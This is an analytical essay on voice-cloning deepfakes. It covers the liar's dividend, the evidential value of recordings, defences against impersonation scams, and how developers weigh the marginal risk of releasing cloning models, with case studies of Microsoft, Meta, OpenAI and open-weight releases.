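Schiff, Schiff and Bueno measured how much a false denial helps a politician. They ran five experiments with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Each participant learned of a real scandal over offensive remarks by one of four former politicians, two from each party. All five experiments used written reports, and two also showed some participants a video of the remarks.

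In four of the experiments, the politician either stayed silent or falsely called the report misinformation or, if it was a video, a deepfake. The researchers wrote two versions of this false claim, one stressing how hard it is to know what is true and the other blaming political opponents. Participants then answered questions such as whether they would vote for the politician or defend him against critics. The table shows the change in support compared with silence, in standard deviations, a unit based on how much people's answers vary.

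| False claim | After a written report | After a video |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can be sure what is true | +0.17 | No reliable gain in 2021 or 2022 |
| Political opponents are to blame | +0.21 | No reliable gain in 2021, +0.14 in 2022 |

The gains in support after written reports are fairly large for a single statement. In the first experiment, 44 percent of people who read about the scandal and saw no reply said they would not support the politician. Among people who saw a reply falsely calling the story misinformation, the share was between 32 and 34 percent.

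Denying a video mostly failed. The one exception came just after the 2022 elections, when party loyalties may have been stronger than usual. By then, the share of people who had never heard of deepfakes had also fallen to 8 percent, from 22 percent in the first experiment. Part of the difference between text and video may come from the wording, because it is harder to believe that somebody manufactured a video than that a news story is wrong.

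Another of the experiments compared the first kind of claim with a plain denial and an apology. The claim won the politician more support than apologising did, but its lead over the plain denial was small enough to be due to chance. Politicians may therefore gain little more from blaming misinformation than from a plain false denial, unless plain denials have also become more believable because people expect fakes. A fact-check that rejected the false claim eliminated its benefit.

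These results support the sceptics, because the liar's dividend was largest for written reports, which people could always dispute without mentioning AI. But Schiff and colleagues finished their experiments before good voice cloning became widely available, and none of the experiments tested audio alone. An audio recording is probably easier to deny than a video, because a video also shows a face and a place, while the voice may be the only thing that identifies the speaker in a leaked phone call.

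The failure of denials against video may also hurt innocent people. If viewers ignore a guilty politician who calls a real video fake, they may also ignore an innocent one who truthfully says the same about a deepfake.

In court, claiming that AI may have generated or altered a piece of evidence can help the defence even if the judges reject the claim. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof*, a 2026 analysis of evidence before the International Criminal Court, makes this point and calls such challenges "synthetic doubt". For example, a commander recorded giving an unlawful order can say that somebody cloned his voice. The prosecution may then have to spend time and money tracing the file and hiring experts, while the defence can raise the objection with almost no effort or expense.

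### How recordings keep people honest

Rini argues that the greatest danger from deepfakes is that people will stop trusting recordings altogether. Most of what we know about public events comes from other people's accounts, and one way recordings support those accounts is by correcting false ones. Richard Nixon denied for months that he had known of the Watergate cover-up, until a tape emerged of him ordering the CIA to obstruct the investigation. In 2018 Junichi Fukuda, a senior Japanese official, denied sexually harassing a reporter, who then released a recording from her phone. He said he couldn't tell whether the voice was his, but the public didn't believe him and he resigned. Both recordings were sound only, the kind that voice cloning imitates.

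Recordings also discourage people from lying, because anyone who describes a public event knows that a recording of it may turn up. Rini considers this the more important effect. She predicts a series of "backstop crises", public disputes that a recording should settle but doesn't, because it might be a deepfake. After enough of them, people would have less reason to be truthful, since they could dismiss any recording that contradicted them.

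Rini called her own prediction speculative, and it is hard to test because nobody can count the lies people decide not to tell. The prediction also mostly concerns public events. People rarely expect to be recorded at home, so recordings never did much to keep private conversations honest.

### What a recording is worth as evidence

Don Fallis argues in *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes* (2020) that deepfakes reduce the amount of information videos carry. As Harris explains in *Real Fakes* (2022), Fallis compares this to coral snakes, whose markings warn predators that they are venomous. Some harmless king snakes have similar markings, and the more of them there are in an area, the less the markings reveal about whether a snake is venomous.

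The same reasoning applies to sound recordings. As an invented example, suppose 1,000 local councillors are accused of asking for a bribe, and 100 of them are guilty. For 20 of the guilty councillors, someone has a genuine recording of the request. The number of innocent councillors, out of 900, who face a convincing fake depends on how easy it is to make one.

| How hard it is to fake the voice | Genuine recordings | Fakes | Chance that a given recording is genuine |
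|---|---|---|---|
| Hardly anyone can imitate these councillors | 20 | 1 | 95% |
| Mimics and editors already produce some fakes | 20 | 10 | 67% |
| Anyone can clone a voice | 20 | 18 | 53% |

The strength of the evidence is the chance that a recording appears if the councillor is guilty, divided by the chance that one appears if he is innocent. That ratio is 180 in the first row (20 percent divided by about 0.11 percent) and 10 in the last (20 percent divided by 2 percent). Genuine recordings are as accurate as before, but a listener who knows nothing else has far less reason to believe them.

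Even in the last row, a recording raises the chance that a councillor is guilty from 10 percent to 53 percent. That is useful evidence, though not enough to convict anyone. *Philosophers tackle deepfakes* (2019) quotes Fallis telling Axios that if deepfakes became cheap and easy, videos would be "no more evidential, no more probative, than a drawing". That would be an exaggeration in this example, unless people faked recordings as readily as they invent drawings.

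The number of fakes also depends on whether anyone wants to make them. Harris points out that a video of a politician using a slur is more suspect than one of the same politician saying a platitude, although both are equally easy to fake. He argues that the threat to knowledge depends on how likely fakes are to exist, not just on whether people can make them. This explains why price can matter even though studios could fake video long before deepfakes. The damage to honest evidence therefore also depends partly on premise 2. If cheaper cloning leads to few extra fakes, a reasonable listener has little new reason for doubt.

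Real listeners may not reason this way. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) looked at comments on a recording that an Israeli news presenter shared in March 2024, in which Sudan's army chief seemed to order soldiers to occupy civilians' homes. Investigators found it was AI-generated. Most commenters distrusted it, but only 10.3 percent of the comments mentioned AI. Commenters mainly judged the recording by who had posted it and whether it fitted their political views. Such an audience would probably judge a genuine recording in much the same way, however good voice cloning was.

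### Whether editing tools had already done the damage

In the example, how much cloning weakens a recording as evidence depends on how many fakes already existed. If mimics and editors had produced ten, cloning lowers the chance that a recording is genuine from 67 to 53 percent. If they had produced one, the chance falls from 95 to 53 percent. The first case is closer to a president's situation, and the second is closer to a headteacher's, because hardly anyone could imitate her before cloning.

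In *Deepfakes and the epistemic apocalypse* (2023), Habgood-Coote replies to Rini that people have always been able to fake recordings. Photographers in the 1840s and 1850s combined negatives and retouched portraits. In 1871 Eugène Appert staged executions with actors, pasted on the heads of real members of the Paris Commune, and sold the results as photographs of the Commune's crimes. When William Mumler went on trial in 1869 over photographs that supposedly showed ghosts, a New York newspaper asked who could trust a photograph from then on.

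People kept trusting photographs, which Habgood-Coote attributes to social practices. By the late 1890s, American journalists had begun to treat faking as a professional disgrace, and news photographers later did the same. On this view, when we believe a news photograph, we rely on a system of people who make, check and publish pictures and punish cheats. Deepfakes are one more way to break the rules, alongside misleading cuts and false captions. They make recordings somewhat less reliable, but they don't change what kind of evidence a recording is.

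Rini had anticipated the comparison with Photoshop and gives four reasons why deepfakes could do more damage:

- Video and sound feel more like real experience than still pictures do.
- A faker can quickly produce a second recording when someone questions the first.
- Machine learning allows people to flood the public with contradictory fakes.
- People already use video to check doubtful photographs, but have nothing comparable with which to check video.

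A second recording helps confirm the first when faking both would take too long. In 2016 Donald Trump's campaign denied that its manager, Corey Lewandowski, had grabbed a reporter, and claimed that no camera had caught it. Journalists then found two videos from different angles, which settled the matter because nobody could have faked both overnight. If someone can clone a voice in minutes, a second audio recording adds much less evidence, unless it comes from an unconnected source.

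Habgood-Coote makes the stronger case about recordings that reach the public through a newspaper or a court, where somebody stakes their reputation on them. His account is weaker for an anonymous clip on Telegram, and weakest for a phone call, where no editor checks what the listener hears. His examples are also nearly all pictures. Forgers had been retouching photographs for well over a century, but until recently almost nobody could fake an ordinary person's voice. Editing tools had therefore already made photographs and video clips of famous people less reliable as proof, but had done little to make a familiar voice less reliable.

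In 2023 he described most deepfakes as unconvincing and laborious to make, but this is no longer true of cloned voices.

### Which defences depended on the voice

Most everyday defences against impersonation are older than good cloning. Some worked because strangers could not copy a voice, and cloning weakens those directly.

| Defence | Did it rely on voices being hard to copy? | What a good clone changes | Who does the checking |
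|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising a relative | Yes | The voice no longer proves who is calling | Whoever answers |
| Bank voice authentication | Yes | A recording of the customer may be enough to pass | The bank |
| Calling back on a known number | No | Nothing | The employee or relative |
| Family password | No | Nothing, unless the caller learns the word | The family |
| Detection software | No, it looks for traces of synthesis | The software has to keep up with each new model | Platforms, phone companies, investigators |
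| Provenance label | No | Nothing, but an ordinary phone call has no label | Whoever records, edits or publishes |

Listeners in experiments often accept a clone as the person it imitates, so recognising a relative's voice is now weak proof of who is speaking. The familiarity may even help a scammer. Kimberly Hyun, who studies voice and persuasion at the University of Cincinnati, told Fortune that people drop their defences when a voice resembles one they know.

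In May, a man telephoned Deborah Del Mastro in California, claimed that a drug cartel had kidnapped her daughter, and played what sounded like the daughter in a panic, as Arshad reported in *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter's voice and fake a kidnapping* (2026). Del Mastro followed his orders for five hours and wired $5,400 to Mexico. The police are still investigating, and a stranger's sobs might have convinced her too. But she believed she had recognised her daughter's voice, which removed the doubt that might have protected her.

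A bank that uses voice authentication stores a numerical description of the customer's voice and compares each caller's voice with it. Google's 2018 cloning system used much the same kind of description to set which voice it produced, so a good clone is close to matching the bank's stored description.

Human mimics could sometimes beat banks' voice checks as well. In 2017 the BBC reporter Dan Simmons asked his non-identical twin to imitate him, and HSBC's system accepted the twin on the eighth attempt. In February 2023 Joseph Cox, a reporter at Vice, got into his own Lloyds Bank account using a clone of his voice made with ElevenLabs. Many more criminals could use cloning, because it requires a recording of the victim rather than help from the victim's twin. A bank can still check a customer's voice alongside their phone or a one-time code, but it should not authorise a payment on the voice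 alone.

**Calling back** works equally well against a clone, a mimic and a forged email. Del Mastro learned the truth as soon as she rang her daughter, who had been at work all along. The Arup employee checked with head office too, but only after paying.

Getting people to call before they pay is difficult. Del Mastro's caller kept her on the line, ordered her not to speak and asked whether anyone was with her. A company's call-back rule works only if it also covers the chief executive's requests and nobody punishes a clerk for delaying an urgent payment.

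**Family passwords.** Hyun recommends that families agree on a secret word. It costs nothing and doesn't depend on the quality of the voice. In a case like Del Mastro's, the supposed daughter was on the line too briefly to answer a question, but her mother could have demanded the word before sending any money. The method fails if the family never agreed on a word or an elderly relative forgets it. A daughter who really has had an accident might also forget it, and her family could then refuse to help her.

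**Detectors.** Software can look for patterns that synthetic speech leaves, but Rini warned of an arms race in which fakers adjust their methods to avoid detection. They can also test a fake against the detector before using it. Even an accurate detector would work poorly on phone calls because so few involve clones. If one call in 10,000 used a clone, a detector that wrongly flagged 1 percent of genuine calls would raise about 100 false alarms for each clone it caught. Detectors are more useful to an investigator who has one suspicious file and time to look for other evidence. Detection also doesn't undo a fake that has already spread, since corrections rarely reach as many people.

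**Provenance labels** record which device or program produced a file and how people later edited it, and a digital signature usually protects them. A valid label can support a claim that a recording is genuine, but a missing one proves little, because many genuine files have none and copying a file can remove it. A whistleblower may also have good reason to remove details that identify her phone. If a mimic speaks into an ordinary phone, the label will correctly describe an unedited recording from that phone, so it can't rule out human impersonation. Tech Policy Press adds that labeling systems are only as credible as the institutions behind them, so they won't persuade people who distrust the certifier.

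Premise 4 therefore holds for a company that calls back before every large payment. It is much weaker for a family that has only ever relied on recognising each other's voices. Existing defences also fail to stop plenty of fraud that doesn't use AI. A survey by Gallup and the Stop Scams Alliance, which Arshad cites, estimates that 15 million American adults lost about $68 billion to scams in 2025. Only 12 percent of the scams in the survey involved AI or a deepfake, as far as the victims knew, so most of these losses came from older methods.

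### Who pays for the checking

Defences that still work take time, and people have to use them on honest callers as well as criminals. Suppose a company makes 200 large payments a week and each call-back takes five minutes. Its staff would spend nearly 17 hours a week on the phone, even in a year when nobody tried to defraud them. Much of that checking would be worth doing anyway because of forged emails, so only the additional checks can be attributed to cloning. Harris similarly argues that if telling real material from fake takes too long, people may stop trying.

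When a recording is in dispute, much of the burden falls on the person who made it. *Securing AI Agents in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) warns that people may have to give up private information, such as location histories, biometric data or unedited sensor recordings, to prove that a recording is real. Organisations may also collect and keep more data in case they need to prove something later. A reporter in the position of Fukuda's accuser might have to hand over her whole phone to rebut a one-sentence denial.

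Doubt also burdens some people more than others. In *What I See is What I Hear* (2026), deaf and hard-of-hearing participants classified 76.4 percent of the clips correctly, compared with 88 percent for hearing participants, mainly because they accepted only about 70 percent of the genuine clips. General advice to be more suspicious could lead them to reject even more genuine clips.

Rini observes that recordings have been especially valuable to people others tend to disbelieve, such as Black Americans who filmed police brutality on their phones. A police force can pay experts to dispute such a video, but the person who filmed it may not be able to afford anyone to defend it.

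## Which baseline to use, and whether a small increase justifies a release

The last step of the argument is that a small addition to harm is acceptable, so a developer may release the tool. Nobody can judge that without knowing how large the addition is, and its size depends on the baseline. A developer with a new voice-cloning model could compare an open release with any of these:

- the world before voice cloning
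- the world with the tools that competitors already offer
- that same world plus the developer's own last model
- a restricted release of the new model, for example only to customers who prove that the speaker agreed

Suppose, with invented numbers, that impersonation fraud would cost a country 100 million dollars a year if voice cloning did not exist. Competitors' tools have raised that to 130 million, and the developer's last model has raised it to 131 million. An open release of the new model would raise the total to 133 million, and a restricted release would raise it to 131.2 million.

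| Baseline | Harm in the baseline (million dollars) | Harm added by an open release (million dollars) | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before voice cloning | 100 | 33 | 33% |
| Competitors' tools | 130 | 3 | 2.3% |
| Competitors' tools and the developer's last model | 131 | 2 | 1.5% |
| Restricted release of the new model | 131.2 | 1.8 | 1.4% |

A release can look dangerous when compared with a world without voice cloning, yet nearly harmless when compared with the world as it is. Both calculations are correct, but they suit different decisions. A parliament that wants to know how much harm voice cloning has done to the country needs the total, 33 million dollars. That total is the wrong figure for a developer deciding whether to release a tool, because 30 million dollars of the harm was caused by other companies, whose tools the developer can't remove.

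Including the developer's own last model in the baseline hides the million dollars a year that this model already adds. Koessler and colleagues point out that AI companies have not settled whether the baseline should include their own current systems or only those of competitors. The comparison with a restricted release gets the least attention, although most developers could choose a restricted release. This comparison separates the harm caused by the model's abilities from the harm caused by giving the model to anyone who asks.

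### Baselines from before and after modern AI

Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, reviewed the safety policies of companies that build large language models. They distinguish a "pre-AI" baseline, such as 2023 technology, from a "post-AI" baseline that includes the most dangerous models already available. The companies were inconsistent about which one they meant. Alaga and Chen fear that with post-AI baselines, each new model can look safe while the total risk becomes unacceptable. They want developers to name their baseline, disclose more about what drives the risk, and prepare to reduce total risk before it gets too high.

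A pre-AI baseline for voice cloning would have to use data from 2022 or earlier, because ElevenLabs opened to the public in January 2023. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) shows how to build such a baseline for other risks by estimating each step of a scenario without language models, using historical rates, incident reports and past cases, and having a specialist review the result. The same method could produce a baseline for distress scams from the American fraud figures for 2022 and the records of the Dominican call centres. But banks, phone networks and criminals have all changed since 2022 for reasons unrelated to cloning, and a comparison with a fixed baseline picks up more of those changes each year.

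A comparison with existing tools is more practical, and sometimes it is the only one available. In *MARIA*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) argue for measuring an AI system against the process it would replace, because the true outcomes of both are often unknown or take too long to emerge. This applies to fraud, where estimates of total losses vary widely. Researchers could still test whether one cloning tool fools more listeners than another. However, an AI system that replaces an old process also removes that process's risks, and a new cloning tool doesn't do this because the older tools remain in use.

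### Ten releases that each add 5 percent

Suppose ten voice-cloning models come out one after another, and each raises the existing level of harm by 5 percent. If that level starts at 100, it ends at 100 × 1.05¹⁰, or about 163.

| Release | Harm afterwards | Increase over the previous level | Increase over the starting level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 105 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 110.3 | 5% | 10.3% |
| 5 | 127.6 | 5% | 27.6% |
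| 10 | 162.9 | 5% | 62.9% |

If ten developers release models in turn and each compares its model with the previous level of harm, each can report a 5 percent increase while harm rises by about 63 percent in total. A rule that allowed at most 10 percent over the starting level would block the second release, but a rule that allowed 10 percent over the previous level would block none. Developers could meet a limit of 1 percent per release and still reach the same total in 49 releases. A yearly limit on each company would stop one company from doing this, but not ten companies that each used their full allowance.

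Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, warn that risk can grow exponentially when existing models are used as the baseline. People may not notice this growth. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) argues that harm can build up through many separate decisions without any single event making the process visible. Voice-cloning fraud would be easy to overlook because it consists of thousands of private losses, many of which victims never report.

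The 63 percent figure is an illustration, not a forecast, because it assumes that every release gives criminals something they lacked. A tenth free tool that only matches the other nine gives them almost nothing. Likeness can also improve only so much. If listeners already accept a clone as the right person four times in five, a perfect clone could raise that rate by only a quarter. Languages, ease of use and live conversation have more room for improvement, so those are the features to examine when a developer describes its new model as a small step.

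### Measuring against the competition

Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) in London, found explicit or implied comparisons with competitors in at least six of thirteen published AI safety policies. The six were from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. These policies concern catastrophes such as biological attacks, not phone scams, but a voice-cloning company could reason in the same way.

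Under its policy at the time, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if a competitor crossed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, since Anthropic would then add little to the risk. It would also have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. Before lowering its own safeguards, OpenAI would have to rigorously confirm the competitor's behaviour and announce the change, and its safeguards would have to stay stronger than the competitor's. Meta counted a model as critical only if a catastrophe would not occur "without this particular model". That test would be useless for voice cloning, because once two equally good tools existed, neither would be necessary for any fraud, so neither would count as critical.

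If criminals can get an equally good clone elsewhere, a safeguard inconveniences honest customers and protects hardly anyone. Williams and colleagues accept this, but they say that lowering a safeguard leaves misuse unchanged only if criminals know about the riskier tool, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing by using both.

A famous company with an easy voice-cloning product could add real harm even though an equally good model is free. A professional call centre can find the free model and pay someone to install it, but a teenager who wants to humiliate a teacher may know only the most famous chatbot, and may give up if it refuses. A cloned voice is also more useful to a scammer who has lip-sync software, or software that can hold the conversation for him.

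Companies may also misjudge their competitors' safeguards, some of which are secret. Anyone can test a voice-cloning product's consent check by signing up, as Consumer Reports did, but outsiders can't see how closely the company monitors its customers afterwards.

Even if every company judged its competitors correctly, the least careful one would set the standard for the rest. European transport regulators instead hold newcomers to a good standard by requiring that a new transport system introduce no more risk than the existing state of the art, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026). Williams and colleagues remark that an airline could hardly persuade a regulator to let it cut safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers.

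The reasoning becomes weaker still when the competitor's tool doesn't exist yet. Koessler and colleagues warn that each company might behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to. *EAs forgot what “marginal” means*, an essay for effective altruists, who try to do the most good with their money and effort, objects to treating a predicted future as the baseline. Such a prediction is speculation, so a developer who says that somebody will release an equal model next year should have to defend that claim as a forecast, which isn't necessary for a model people can already download.

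### "If I don't, someone else will"

Some critics reject the marginal-risk approach on moral grounds. They argue that other people's recklessness doesn't excuse one's own, especially when strangers bear the risk. A company may not leave an open trench across a pavement just because another company has already left one there. The critics also think that judging each release by its marginal risk discourages cooperation. If three companies offer equally good cloning tools that together add 30 million dollars of fraud, each can truthfully say that withdrawing its own tool would prevent almost none of it. If all three agreed to withdraw, they might prevent the full 30 million, but a company that treats the others' behaviour as fixed will never propose such an agreement.

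In *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975), Jonathan Glover discussed a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons because somebody equally able would otherwise take it. Glover distinguished this excuse from the claim that one's own contribution is too small to matter. Against the second excuse, he imagined 100 bandits raiding a village where 100 people each have a bowl of 100 beans for lunch. If every bandit takes one bean from every bowl, none of them noticeably reduces anyone's lunch, yet the whole village goes hungry. Glover concluded that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the harm. By the same reasoning, a developer who adds 5 percent can't treat it as nothing just because nobody would notice it.

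Glover was more cautious about the weapons scientist. If a replacement is waiting, refusing the job may not directly prevent any harm. But people who use this excuse tend to forget the side effects, such as their example encouraging others. Derek Parfit went further in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He imagined two people who shoot a third at the same moment, each with a bullet that would have killed him on its own. Neither makes a difference, given what the other does, but Parfit held that both act wrongly because together they kill him.

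Some courts take a similar view. Williams and colleagues describe a worker who spends time at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine's operator can argue that the worker would have fallen ill even without exposure at that mine, but in some jurisdictions all five operators would still be liable.

The comparison with voice cloning is imperfect. A mine exposes its own workers to harm, while a cloning model harms nobody until a criminal misuses it, and most people use it honestly. The developer's responsibility is therefore closer to that of a company selling something both useful and dangerous. Such a company is responsible for misuse to a degree that depends on what the product is good for and how easily the company could have made misuse harder.

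An agreement to hold back is also unlikely to work for voice cloning. Only a handful of companies can afford to build the largest AI models, so they could at least negotiate with one another, but hobbyists such as James Betker can build a voice-cloning program at home. An agreement among the big companies would not bind these hobbyists or remove the copies of a model that thousands of people already have. The objection about cooperation is therefore much weaker here. Companies that sell cloning could still agree to check for consent, if only to deter impulsive users.

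### Benefits and cheap precautions

Defenders of release reply that withholding a tool prevents little fraud if an equally good one is free, and that it also denies people something valuable. OpenAI's *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (2024) describes how doctors at Lifespan, an American health system, used the company's Voice Engine model to restore the voice of a young patient who had lost fluent speech because of a vascular brain tumour. They used the audio from a video the patient had recorded for a school project, which would not have been enough for a tool that needed an hour of clean speech.

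The benefit is real, but the reply applies the marginal comparison only to the harm. If an equally good tool is free, the patient's doctors can use that one, so the new release adds little benefit. A developer who wants credit for restoring voices has to show that its model does something the free ones can't, such as support another language or sound closer to the patient. But those improvements would also help a scammer, so the developer has to count the added risk as well.

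The patient's case also doesn't support an open release, because the hospital got the benefit while OpenAI was sharing the model only with selected partners. But restricted access can exclude some patients. OpenAI now requires the speaker to read out a consent sentence in the same voice as the sample, which somebody who has lost that voice may be unable to do. A company would need a way for a hospital or relative to vouch for such a patient, while anyone can run a downloaded model without asking.

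Established industries don't accept a risk merely because it is small compared with what already exists. Ziosi and colleagues cite British nuclear rules, under which a yearly risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant is unacceptable and one below one in a million is broadly acceptable. They also describe the principle that operators should reduce risks as far as is reasonably practicable. Nobody has set a comparable limit for voice-cloning fraud, and it would be hard to measure, but developers could follow that principle without one. If a consent check would prevent some abuse and takes most honest users a minute, leaving it out is hard to defend, however small the total increase in harm.

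A small increase in risk does not justify a release by itself, but it can be part of the justification if the developer has counted benefits against the same baseline and taken the easy precautions. The developer should also consider whether it could reverse the decision. The actual releases differ most in whether they can be reversed.

### What Microsoft and Meta withheld

Microsoft published its method for VALL-E in January 2023 but not the model, warning that people could use it to impersonate a speaker or fool voice identification. Later that year, programmers outside the company used Microsoft's paper to build and release a working version of VALL-E X, a related multilingual model. When Microsoft presented VALL-E 2 in June 2024, it called the system purely a research project and had no plans to offer it to the public.

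Meta made much the same choice in June 2023 with Voicebox, which could imitate a voice from a two-second sample. According to Meta's *Introducing Voicebox* (2023), the model got 1.9 percent of words wrong, compared with 5.9 percent for Microsoft's VALL-E, and ran up to 20 times faster. Meta withheld the model and code "because of the potential risks of misuse", but published a paper that explained the method and described a detector for Voicebox's output. The Independent noted that Meta did not point to any specific harm. Meta did not name a baseline either, and it compared Voicebox with VALL-E, which Microsoft had also withheld, although the public could already buy voice cloning from ElevenLabs.

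In October 2024 a group led from Shanghai Jiao Tong University released F5-TTS, an open-weight model that uses the same mathematical technique as Voicebox and was trained on the same task, filling in missing stretches of speech. If we treat the two models as roughly equal, Meta's decision not to release Voicebox delayed free access to such a tool by about 16 months. In the invented example, where an open release adds 2 million dollars of harm a year, that delay would prevent about 2.7 million dollars of fraud. Withholding a model can therefore prevent some fraud even if someone else will release a similar one, but only until they do. Meta probably shortened the delay by publishing its method.

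### OpenAI's slow release of Voice Engine

OpenAI developed Voice Engine in late 2022 and first released it without its ability to copy a voice from a 15-second sample. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024), the model powered ChatGPT's spoken replies from September 2023 and a service for developers from that November, both with voices based on professional actors. OpenAI could therefore sell natural speech without letting customers imitate anyone they chose.

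In March 2024 OpenAI described testing Voice Engine, its voice-cloning tool, with a small group of partners. It decided not to release the tool widely because of the potential for misuse, especially in an election year. Partners had to get the speaker's explicit consent and tell listeners that the voice was artificial, and they could not let individual users create their own voices. OpenAI also watermarked the audio and monitored its use. By then ElevenLabs had been selling voice cloning for more than a year, and somebody had already used it for the fake Biden call in New Hampshire. Compared with the tools already on sale, a public release of Voice Engine might have added little risk. OpenAI instead considered how well society was prepared, and urged banks to stop relying on voice authentication.

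OpenAI loosened the restrictions slowly. In a later launch of speech models, it still allowed only preset voices but planned to add custom ones, The Decoder reported. In December 2025, *Updates for developers building with voice* (Salama, 2025) announced broader access to custom voices, but only for "eligible customers". By September 2026 the feature worked with GPT-Live-1, which can listen and speak at the same time, according to OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API*. Customers must still go through the sales team to copy a voice, and each organisation can create at most 20 voices from recordings.

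Google also started selling voice cloning with a consent check that month. Its Gemini 3.8 speech models clone a voice from 30 seconds of audio after the check (Constantin, 2026, *Gemini 3.8 TTS can design voices from prompts and clone them*).

We have no good way to tell how much fraud OpenAI's caution prevented, and a lack of visible harm from one model is poor evidence that the next will be harmless. In *machines of ruthless efficiency*, Carlini recalls attending a meeting about OpenAI's early language model GPT-2 to argue that the company's caution was unreasonable. GPT-2 turned out to be harmless, but Carlini now thinks he was right for the wrong reasons, because the model was too weak to do damage and the people who worried about its successors had the better argument.

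### Open-weight models in 2025 and 2026

In May 2025, Resemble AI released Chatterbox, an open-weight model that clones a voice from a few seconds of speech. The software adds an inaudible watermark to everything it produces, but users run it on their own computers and can remove that step from the code. They also don't have to pass the consent check in Resemble's paid product, which was stricter than most.

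In August 2025, Microsoft openly released VibeVoice, a model that generates long conversations between several speakers and can copy their voices from samples. Microsoft said the model was meant to advance research, but it removed the code in early September, saying people had used the tool in ways that did not fit that purpose. By then other programmers had made copies, as the licence allowed, and they continued to share them.

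A company that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw it. In October 2026 OpenAI told customers that it was retiring its older text-to-speech models, apparently including those that Voice Engine had powered. Snell (2026) complained in *OpenAI silences familiar voices* that the change had caused him a great deal of work. Such withdrawals burden honest users and give some of them a good reason to prefer a model they can keep. But they also allow a developer who underestimated a model's harm to limit it, whereas the developer of an open-weight model has to estimate the harm correctly before release.

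Alibaba's Qwen team released Qwen3-TTS in January 2026 to help others with research and development. A developer planning a similar release today could fairly argue that it would add little risk in the ten languages Qwen3-TTS already supports. That argument fails for a language that no good free model covers yet, where families and banks may still rely on a voice to confirm who is speaking. The argument was also weaker for Alibaba than for later developers, because Alibaba could not count Qwen3-TTS among the models already available.
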